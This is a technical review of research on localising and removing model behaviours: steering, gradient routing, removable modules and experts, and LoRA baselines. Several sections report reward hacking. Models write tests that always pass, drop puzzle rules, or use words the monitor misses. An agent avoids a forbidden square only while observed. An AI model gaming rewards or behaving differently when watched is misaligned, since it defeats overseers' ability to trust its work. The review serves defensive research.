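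For harmless tasks, the cost of steering depended on the kind of training. It didn't reduce accuracy when Kaczér and colleagues taught the model to answer questions in Faroese from worked examples. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, however, it prevented any improvement. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering but ended at 66.0% with α = 1 and 38.3% with α = 5. A likely reason is that the added vector distorts the answers from which the model learns. (The next section includes a comparison on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.)

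Teaching a model new facts can make it invent false ones more often. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), a model trained on 1,000 recent facts answered 93% of questions about them correctly, but it also hallucinated more. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level and lowered accuracy on the new facts to 79%. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training, while the model answered questions, reduced hallucination just as much but lowered accuracy to 37%.

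Preserving knowledge doesn't guarantee that other behaviour stays the same, though. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that steering with the vector for one trait hardly affected MMLU scores but did affect refusals. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy raised the share of unsafe requests that the model fully answered on one test from 42% to 59%, but slightly improved safety on another. Steering against hallucination made all three models tested much safer on two of the three safety tests, even though they still hallucinated heavily. Part of that gain may have come from reversing damage done by the training data.

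### Why two behaviours can rise together

Behaviours can become linked before fine-tuning begins. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links deliberately in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two habits. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the habits, such as the duck style.

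The other habit also appeared, in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it, across three characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. It never appeared when the models had been trained only on the documents or fine-tuned only on the first habit. The documents had linked the two habits, but the link stayed hidden until later training activated one of them.

In Qwen, the second habit appeared in 49% to 93% of answers after fine-tuning on the habit from the documents, but in at most 10% after fine-tuning instead on a similar habit, such as explaining science like an ordinary teacher. The documents may have taught some of this selectivity directly. For example, Hahm and colleagues' instructions for generating documents about a character who loves owls and acacia trees included a rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

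Couplings can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the duck style alone, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of the relevant answers, although no document had mentioned both the duck style and whisky. The corresponding rates for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

Emergent misalignment may have a similar origin. If pretraining texts about malicious programmers describe both their insecure code and their other bad behaviour, later training on insecure code could also bring out the other behaviour. Hahm and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary pretraining creates such couplings, and they don't yet know how models store them.

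Steering experiments by Hahm and colleagues suggest that couplings will be hard to remove by separating two directions. When they added the vector for Ducky's style to the model that had read the documents, it discouraged friendships in up to 70% of answers. The rate still reached 60% after they removed the part of that vector that pointed along the direction for discouraging friendships. Training the model to unlearn the unwanted habit before fine-tuning reduced the habit's rate to zero for all three characters, but the developer has to know which habit to target.

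### Keeping the list of features correct

Weight freezing can fail if the developer freezes the wrong weights, but the frozen weights stay the same however long training lasts, and anyone can check this by comparing their values before and after training. A constraint on features needs a list of every feature through which the behaviour could return, without any that the wanted skill depends on. The list also has to stay correct as all the weights change. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, the original list became inadequate within two epochs, so a developer might have to repeat the search for features during training.

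Each search also depends on having prompts that reveal the misbehaviour, and ordinary prompts can easily miss it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the training data. In GPT-4.1, similar cues brought out misalignment even after training on the educational version of the insecure code, which had seemed safe in the original study.

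This is a warning about mixed data in particular, since Kaczér and colleagues used a similar defence, although they chose their helpful examples more carefully. It also matters for BLOCK-EM, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu used general prompts both to find the features and to test the result. At both stages, they could have missed a feature that becomes active only in contexts resembling the training data.

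## Can a behaviour be directed into chosen parameters as it is learned?

Gradient routing trains a network so that a behaviour develops in reserved parameters. The developer therefore does not have to search for the parts behind the behaviour, and deleting the reserved parameters after training should remove it.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In the masked training step, each example i gets its own mask:

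θ ← θ − η (mᵢ ⊙ gᵢ)

For instance, a story labelled as being about forests might update only a few reserved neurons, while other stories update the whole network.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient in the middle layers for every dimension of the residual stream except one. That dimension also came to represent related words. The output words most closely aligned with it included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not blocked gradients for those words.

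In an effect called absorption, a feature that labelled examples have built in the reserved part of the network also helps to predict related examples that have no label. This lowers the error on those examples, so training does less to build the same feature in the rest of the network.

A network with two weights shows the simplest form of the effect. Its output is a + b, where a is reserved and b is not. Both weights start at zero, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². Half of the examples are labelled and train only a, while the other half train both weights. As a result, a grows twice as fast as b, and training ends with a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. Deleting a then removes two thirds of the behaviour. If the developer had discarded the labelled examples instead, the network would still have learned the whole behaviour from the unlabelled ones.

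Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as unwanted, added neurons for them, and deleted those neurons after training. When some of the unwanted stories had no label, routing removed more of the unwanted ability than data filtering, in which a model is trained from scratch without the labelled stories. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed. The results were also sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask weights.

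The damage was plainer in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, where they wanted to preserve performance. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text, followed by two examples of the biology text. The loss remained above its original level by 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the biology figure lowered it only to 0.17, which again suggests absorption.

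### Masking weights instead of activations

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In every layer, they reserve one attention head and 64 MLP neurons for the unwanted data, and they sort the training examples into three groups:

| Label | Reserved weights during the forward pass | Weights that train |
|---|---|---|
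| Unwanted | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Wanted | Set to zero | All the others |
| None | Active | All |

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. Training on the wanted examples prepares the network for this, because it has to do well on those examples without the reserved weights.

Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations, and the equations for an MLP block show how knowledge can leak past such a mask. Let the block compute h = φ(W₁x) and y = W₂h, and let d be the gradient of the loss at y. The gradients for the two matrices are

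for W₂: d hᵀ

for W₁: ((W₂ᵀd) ⊙ φ′(W₁x)) xᵀ

Blocking the gradient at h sets the second expression to zero but leaves the first unchanged. Unwanted text can therefore still alter W₂, which contains the vectors that the supposedly protected neurons write into the residual stream. The block also cuts the path back to earlier layers, which distorts the gradients of weights that are meant to be trained. Selective gradient masking instead computes every gradient normally and then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero. It does this in all layers, whereas the original method masked only some.

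Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They removed the labels from some of the Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that misses cases. A filter lets these stories into the training data, and the filtered models' Spanish improved sharply as the share of missed stories rose. With 1% missed, selective masking removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter would, but the resulting model's English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of its training.

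The researchers measured the leak by calculating how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same Spanish loss. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens (20% of the Spanish text) had no label. The resulting model had about the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

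The gradients partly support absorption as the explanation. When the researchers switched off all masking, the reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, relative to their size. But the other weights received only slightly smaller updates from Spanish than from English, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little leaked.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

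In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using an existing classifier's labels to identify biology articles. They compared selective masking with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table converts each loss into training compute, so a figure of 38% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

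| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one, because the same compute went into training them on fewer subjects. Selective masking removed the most biology and did less harm to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But the weak filter removed nearly as much and did far less harm to everything else. Selective masking is worth the extra harm only if the last few percentage points of removal matter, as they might for dangerous knowledge that a capable model can pick up from very few examples.

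The removed knowledge was slow to return. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps until the model knew as much biology as one trained on everything. This took 350 steps after selective masking or strict filtering, and 325 after weak filtering. It took only 50 after RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by pushing its internal vectors for unwanted text towards a random direction. Selective masking may have slowed the return partly because it left the model slightly weaker overall. When the researchers started the weakly filtered model from an earlier checkpoint whose general knowledge matched the selectively masked model's, the two recovered at a similar pace in the later steps.

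### One training run, several models

A developer may want to withhold an ability from the public but offer it to vetted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving each restricted subject its own module, a small group of extra neurons in every MLP block. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A batch of virology text always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only half the time. When the shared weights are updated less often, the subject is better isolated, but the model learns it less well.

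A mask that changes from batch to batch could lead to the momentum problem described earlier. Like Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues use a separate AdamW optimizer for each set of parameters, which lets them skip a set's update completely.

Switching modules on and off let one model imitate five models trained on differently filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. When every example had a label, LoRA did about as well, using a model trained only on general text with an adapter then added for each subject. When half of the data had no labels, deleting the routed model's modules removed much more knowledge of the restricted subjects than filtering or LoRA did. After the deletion, the routed model predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA.

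With complete labels, the method's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between a model without the restricted subject and one trained on everything widened with size, although Roland and colleagues note that larger models still had more knowledge of the deleted subject in absolute terms. The researchers had not applied the method to Anthropic's production models, and they don't know whether later instruction training would preserve the separation.

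### Routing reward hacks into a removable adapter

All these experiments sort texts that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, and it may discover reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task. Developers can penalise the hacks that a monitor detects. But undetected hacks then score higher than detected ones, so the model may learn those instead. Cloud and colleagues saw this in a small grid world, where an agent penalised for visiting a forbidden square learned to avoid it only when the square was being observed.

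Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried to avoid this with GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). The monitor's verdict determines which weights learn from an attempt, but never changes the reward. The original model stays frozen, and every MLP block gets two adapters of equal size:

output = MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

The retain adapter g_R is for wanted behaviour, and the forget adapter g_F is for hacks. Like the detachable adapters described earlier, both start with no effect on the output. In Qwen3-8B, each has 64 neurons per layer, and together they increase the model's parameter count by about 0.7%. Ward and colleagues tried LoRA too, but it separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA updates to the same matrix add together, so they tend to learn the same things from unflagged attempts.

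| Attempt | Active adapters | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | Both | No update | Double update |
| Not flagged | Both | Normal update | Normal update |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Normal update | No update |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The anchor tasks prepare the model for this by training it without the adapter. They should be similar to the main task but offer no opportunity to hack.

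The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty on flagged attempts. If a flagged attempt trained only one of two equal adapters at normal strength, it would have about half its usual influence. The model would then learn detectable hacks more slowly than undetectable ones, which is the bias GRAFT is meant to avoid.

The method also needs a change to how attempts are scored. Ward and colleagues use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the monitor flags two of four attempts. Both earned a reward of 1, while the unflagged attempts earned 1 and 0. The group average is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts would score +0.25 and −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from those two, so on balance the scores would discourage whatever it did. GRAFT instead uses the average of the unflagged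 attempts, 0.5, which gives balanced scores of +0.5 and −0.5. (GRPO then divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't affect the balance.)

### The optimizer correction

The Adam optimizer would undo much of this routing. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and another of its square, v, and moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. If the gradient doubles, √v soon doubles too, and the step stays the same size. GRAFT therefore calculates the two averages from different gradients:

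m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ²

Here g is the gradient after routing, and ḡ is what it would have been without routing. The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly old values lose weight in the averages.

Suppose that every attempt would give a weight a gradient of 1, and that the monitor flags 90% of attempts. Leaving out the anchor tasks, the steps are:

| Adapter | Average routed gradient | Step with ordinary Adam | Step with the correction |
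|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 | 0.1 / 1 = 0.1 |
| Forget | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 = 1 | 1.9 / 1 = 1.9 |

Ordinary Adam would give both adapters equal steps, as if most attempts had not been flagged. The correction makes the steps differ as intended while keeping their total at 2, the same as without routing.

### Results with Qwen3-8B

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles, such as reaching 98 from the numbers 44, 19 and 35. The model writes one program that contains its solution and another that tests it, and earns the reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number must be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detects only tests that always pass.

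Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts. With a reward penalty, it stopped writing tests that always pass but removed the rule on about 26% of attempts, and a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

With GRAFT, the model wrote tests that always pass on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, it cheated in any way on only 1.6%. On a version of the puzzle where cheating is impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model. (An appendix table gives a larger gain in task performance, from 60.2% to 79.2%.)

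One control trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted the forget adapter. This model solved the puzzles equally well but cheated on about 22% of attempts. So deleting half the new neurons was not enough to remove the cheating, and the gain in honest skill didn't depend on routing.

Preventative steering, described in the previous section, and inoculation prompting both reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and both had lower solve rates than GRAFT. Inoculation prompting asks for or permits cheating during training, then drops that instruction. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, it did as well as GRAFT, so GRAFT's advantage over this simpler method may be limited to tasks where the model can cheat almost all the time.

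### Smaller and larger tests

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on six toy tasks. In one, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". When detected words were penalised, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method across the six tasks, including hacks that the monitor couldn't detect.

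GRAFT also showed weaknesses in these tests. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six environments. The main runs used the same tasks for anchor training, with a penalty for flagged attempts, so GRAFT still used some penalties. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model attempted the hack so consistently that it produced no honest answers to learn from. A penalty worked slightly better there because it discouraged hacking.

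The largest test used supervised training instead of rewards. Qwen3-32B learned from recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. Each model was then explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while Qwen3-32B before this training and a version trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks. A version trained without routing cheated on about 80%.

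Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring such an instruction may not be desirable, and present the result only as evidence that routing can suppress a tendency. Without the instruction, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods. The version without routing also solved more tasks. Each method had only one training run.

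### Why undetected hacks might disappear too

Undetected hacks still earn a full reward and update the retain adapter, so it is not obvious why GRAFT suppresses them. In the puzzles, the likely reason is that the model never explored them. The detectable hack already earned the full reward, so the model had little to gain from finding another. A lack of exploration can't explain the 32B experiment, where the training data were fixed, or the toy tasks in which the model used undetectable hacks throughout training.

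Like preventative steering, the forget adapter may also work by making hacks likely already, which leaves the retain adapter less to learn from them. Another possibility is absorption, in which an undetected hack mainly strengthens hacking features that the forget adapter already has. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak, because gradient sizes separated less clearly in their toy tasks than in the experiment with Spanish.

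The forget adapter learned something broader than the hack it was trained on. On other programming problems with a similar layout, the model with both adapters cheated 39.6% of the time, often by copying the expected answers into its program, which had not been possible in the puzzles. The original model cheated 11.5% of the time, and deleting the forget adapter brought the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, the adapter hardly increased cheating.

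All the monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. They didn't test a language model as the monitor or measure how often penalties cause this problem in practice.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Pretrained models already contain knowledge that a developer may want to remove, and Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight at a time. Their method, REX, has four steps:

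1. Add eight experts to every layer. Each is a copy of an existing expert that hazardous text uses more often than ordinary text does. Scale down the originals of these copies to weaken the knowledge they hold.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. Ordinary text updates only the old experts and the router, and can't use the new experts.
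3. During this training, penalise the router when it sends too little hazardous text to the new experts or too much ordinary text.
4. Delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining ones.

The table shows accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The last three rows show accuracy after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instruction data, from which Jin and colleagues had removed life-science material.

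| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

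Deleting the new experts left much of the knowledge in place, and RMU alone lowered the scores further than deletion alone. Still, the new experts held a good deal of it. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, before any RMU, deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

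The main advantage appeared after fine-tuning, when RMU alone lost most of its effect. Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, but a developer can get that result only by fine-tuning the model with the new experts attached and then deleting them. The public version doesn't include those experts, so the row above is a better guide to what would happen if someone downloaded and fine-tuned it. In that row, Qwen3.5 recovered from 32.4% to 63.0%, even when fine-tuned without life-science data. REX's effect lasted better on the corresponding cybersecurity test, where the same kind of fine-tuning raised the score from 28.2% to 35.9%.

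### Labels, capacity and lost skills

Routing needs labels during training, so a developer has to anticipate the unwanted behaviour, as with concept ablation. Absorption makes missing labels less harmful, but Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, as did Shilov and colleagues in the Spanish test. A real classifier may consistently miss one kind of example, as the monitors did in the GRAFT experiments. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) combines routing with automatic clustering, which groups the training data by meaning without labels, but someone would still have to identify which groups contain the behaviour to remove.

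The reserved parameters also take up capacity. GRAFT's adapters add less than 1% to the size of the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the modules of Roland and colleagues add up to 10% to the MLP parameters in use. A less visible problem is that a well-isolated part may learn its subject badly. Before Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights from their Wikipedia model, its biology knowledge only matched that of an ordinary model after 15% of its training. A larger reserved part with looser masking raised this to 70%, but more biology knowledge then remained after the deletion. A developer who wants both a capable full version and a safe public one must compromise between them.

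Deletion can also remove useful skills. In GRAFT, unflagged attempts train both adapters, so some of the honest skill may end up in the forget adapter. On the four sets of programming prompts where that adapter hardly increased cheating, deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. REX also removed knowledge of subjects close to the one it targeted. After deletion and RMU, Intern-S2 answered 68.2% of ordinary biology and health questions correctly, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2%, respectively. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because making vaccines and making biological weapons require overlapping knowledge.

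## How does selective updating compare with standard fine-tuning?

A developer who wants to change one behaviour has simpler options than gradient routing or circuit discovery, such as fine-tuning the whole model at a well-chosen learning rate, penalising it for departing from its original outputs, mixing older data into the training set, or using LoRA. Selective updating is worth the extra work only if it outperforms the best of these. Many of the studies described so far compared it mainly with full fine-tuning, and several of them tested only one learning rate.

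### What LoRA learns and forgets

Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). For each subject, they used both raw text (up to 20 billion tokens) and a much smaller set of questions with answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the table, "learned" is the best score on new programming or mathematics problems, and "kept" is the average on three older tests of common sense and school science. The two scores don't always come from the same point in training.

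| Training data | Learned, LoRA | Learned, full | Kept, LoRA | Kept, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Programming, questions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, questions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

These LoRA runs used rank 256, except for the 50.9% result, which used rank 64. LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning after training on programming, but hardly any less after mathematics. Some of its advantage came from learning less. At rank 16, a more common setting, it solved only 35.8% of the programming problems after four passes through the questions. But when LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on those problems, it still forgot less. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

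Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) finds that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if the adapters cover all the layers, especially the MLP blocks, and have enough capacity for the dataset. The company tested ranks from 1 to 512 in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, again searching for each learning rate separately. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at almost the same pace. Low-rank LoRA learned more slowly once it ran out of capacity, and large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

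Even a rank-1 LoRA was enough for reinforcement learning. The company attributes this to each attempt yielding only about one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

One of these results is relevant to pinpoint tuning and other methods that train only attention heads. LoRA on the attention matrices alone learned less well than LoRA on the MLP blocks alone, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). A model may therefore learn less well if only its heads are trained, even when the developer chooses them well.

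Thinking Machines Lab measured learning, not retention, and the evidence on retention is less consistent. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but that it could forget more at large learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial part of the model's earlier ability. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for older data recovered about four percentage points. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports one comparison in which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning (6.62 against 5.30) and another in which it forgot less (0.43 against 2.69). LoRA is a strong baseline for retention, but it does not reliably prevent forgetting.

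### Why a badly tuned baseline proves little

In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A study that uses the same rate for both will therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage. The same problem arises when a study compares full fine-tuning with training a few components, because a rate that suits training 64 heads may be much too high for training every weight.

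Selective updating can look better than full fine-tuning simply because the full fine-tuning used too high a learning rate. Suppose full fine-tuning at a high rate gains 20 points on the target task and loses 12 on older tasks, while training only the located components gains 18 and loses 5. If full fine-tuning at a lower rate also gains 18 but loses only 3, selective updating has no advantage in this case.

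Lowering the learning rate doesn't always work so well. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on correct answers that the models had written themselves. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ caused less forgetting than 10⁻⁴, but the models didn't reach the same performance on the target task, even with more passes through the data.

A fair test therefore needs many runs of each method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted performance on the new task against performance on earlier ones. For each method, they kept only the runs that no other run beat on both measures, then compared the resulting curves. Few of the circuit-level studies compare methods nearly this thoroughly.

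### Penalising drift and replaying old data

The usual measure of how far a model's outputs have moved is the KL divergence. If p(y) is the original model's probability for the next token y, and q(y) is the fine-tuned model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the original gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. A developer can add this to the training loss:

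L = L_target + β · KL

This is a form of the L_keep term in which the original model supplies the desired outputs, so the developer needs extra prompts but no labels. Replay serves the same purpose by mixing real examples from old or general data into training.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the *new* task predicts how much a model forgets. They showed this most clearly by taking a small image network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing, and training it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Supervised training might use "2" as the label for a picture of a 4, which forces a large change, whereas reinforcement learning also rewards the "4" that the network already tends to give. A curve based only on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing.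 In language models it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the number of weights changed was a consistent predictor, which counts against the idea that changing fewer weights is safer in itself.

The evidence that a KL penalty prevents forgetting is weaker. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning forgot much less than supervised training, and that removing its KL penalty made little difference except in Llama trained to follow instructions. They attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model has just produced. Training on such answers already keeps the model close to its starting point, so a penalty adds little. It might help more in supervised training, where the data can pull the model much further away.

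They also found that supervised training could gain some of this benefit. Generating a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass substantially reduced forgetting, but collecting all the answers from the original model was not enough. A developer can therefore improve retention by changing the data, without selecting any weights.

Replay restored the Gnani.AI model's English and greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although mixed data can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary tests won't find.

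### What each option costs

Full fine-tuning uses much more memory than running the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model at 62 GB and its gradients, which are stored at higher precision, at 128 GB. Adam's two running averages would take another 256 GB at that precision. LoRA needs gradients and running averages only for its adapters.

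Computation differs less. For an N × N weight matrix and one token, the forward pass takes N² multiplications, sending the gradient to earlier layers takes another N², and computing the matrix's own gradient takes a third:

full fine-tuning: 3N²

LoRA of rank R: 2N² + 6NR

For an N × N weight matrix with N = 4,096, LoRA with rank R = 8 needs 67% of the computation of standard fine-tuning. A frozen matrix above a trained layer needs 2N² multiply-adds per token, and one below all the trained layers needs only N², because no gradient has to reach it. A simple mask over scattered weights saves no computation, since the program computes the whole gradient and then discards most of it. A KL penalty adds a forward pass through the original model.

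Locating the parts can take about half an hour, as with IFCLoRA, or a whole extra training run, as with CircuitLoRA.

| Method | Target gain | Retention | Data needed | Localisation cost | Training memory | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | High if well tuned | Varies; can be very poor | Target examples | None | High | Simple, but sensitive to learning rate |
| Full, with KL penalty | Lower if the penalty is too strong | Little extra benefit in most reinforcement learning tests | Target examples and general prompts | None | Highest, if the original model is also loaded | Moderate |
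| Full, with replay | Sometimes lower | Often much better | Target examples and old or general data | None | High | Simple if such data are available |
| LoRA | Equal to full if capacity is sufficient | Usually better than full | Target examples | None | Low | Easiest |
| Frozen layers | Depends on the layers | Depends on the layers | Target examples, sometimes others for choosing layers | None to several trial runs | Medium | Simple once chosen |
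| Located components | Sometimes equal to full | Often better than full; not clearly better than LoRA | Target examples and usually paired or labelled prompts | Minutes to a full training run | Low to high, depending on the code | Hardest |

LoRA is considerably easier to use. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, gives instructions for reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results. A developer who trains located heads has to choose prompts, run the search, write the masks and check for the optimizer problems described at the beginning.

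### Sparse changes that nobody imposed

Reinforcement learning seems to be a natural case of selective updating. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training with seven reinforcement learning methods. Only about 5–30% of the weights had changed, although nobody had set up the training to leave the rest alone. Supervised fine-tuning usually changed 85–94%.

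The changed weights were scattered through nearly every matrix, and the updates had almost the highest possible rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates. Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the original model on the same data, allowing only those weights to change. Average accuracy was higher than after full training, by 1.6 points with one training method and 2.4 points with another. More than 90% of the weights ended within 10⁻⁵ of the values they reached in full training, and all ended within 10⁻⁴.

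This shows that the weights outside the mask were not needed in that run. It doesn't give a developer a way to choose a mask in advance, because the mask came from a finished run. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance, so a mask from an earlier run would be only partly right.

Later work attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, which has too few digits to record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is roughly 0.00008, or about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical learning rate of 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy in which small changes add up,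 so the rounded weights may change later.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also criticise Mukherjee and colleagues for treating any difference up to 0.00001 as no change. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.001 are only about 0.000008 apart, so this threshold misses some real changes to small weights. Using a test that accounts for each weight's size, Zhu and colleagues found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–19% after supervised training. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

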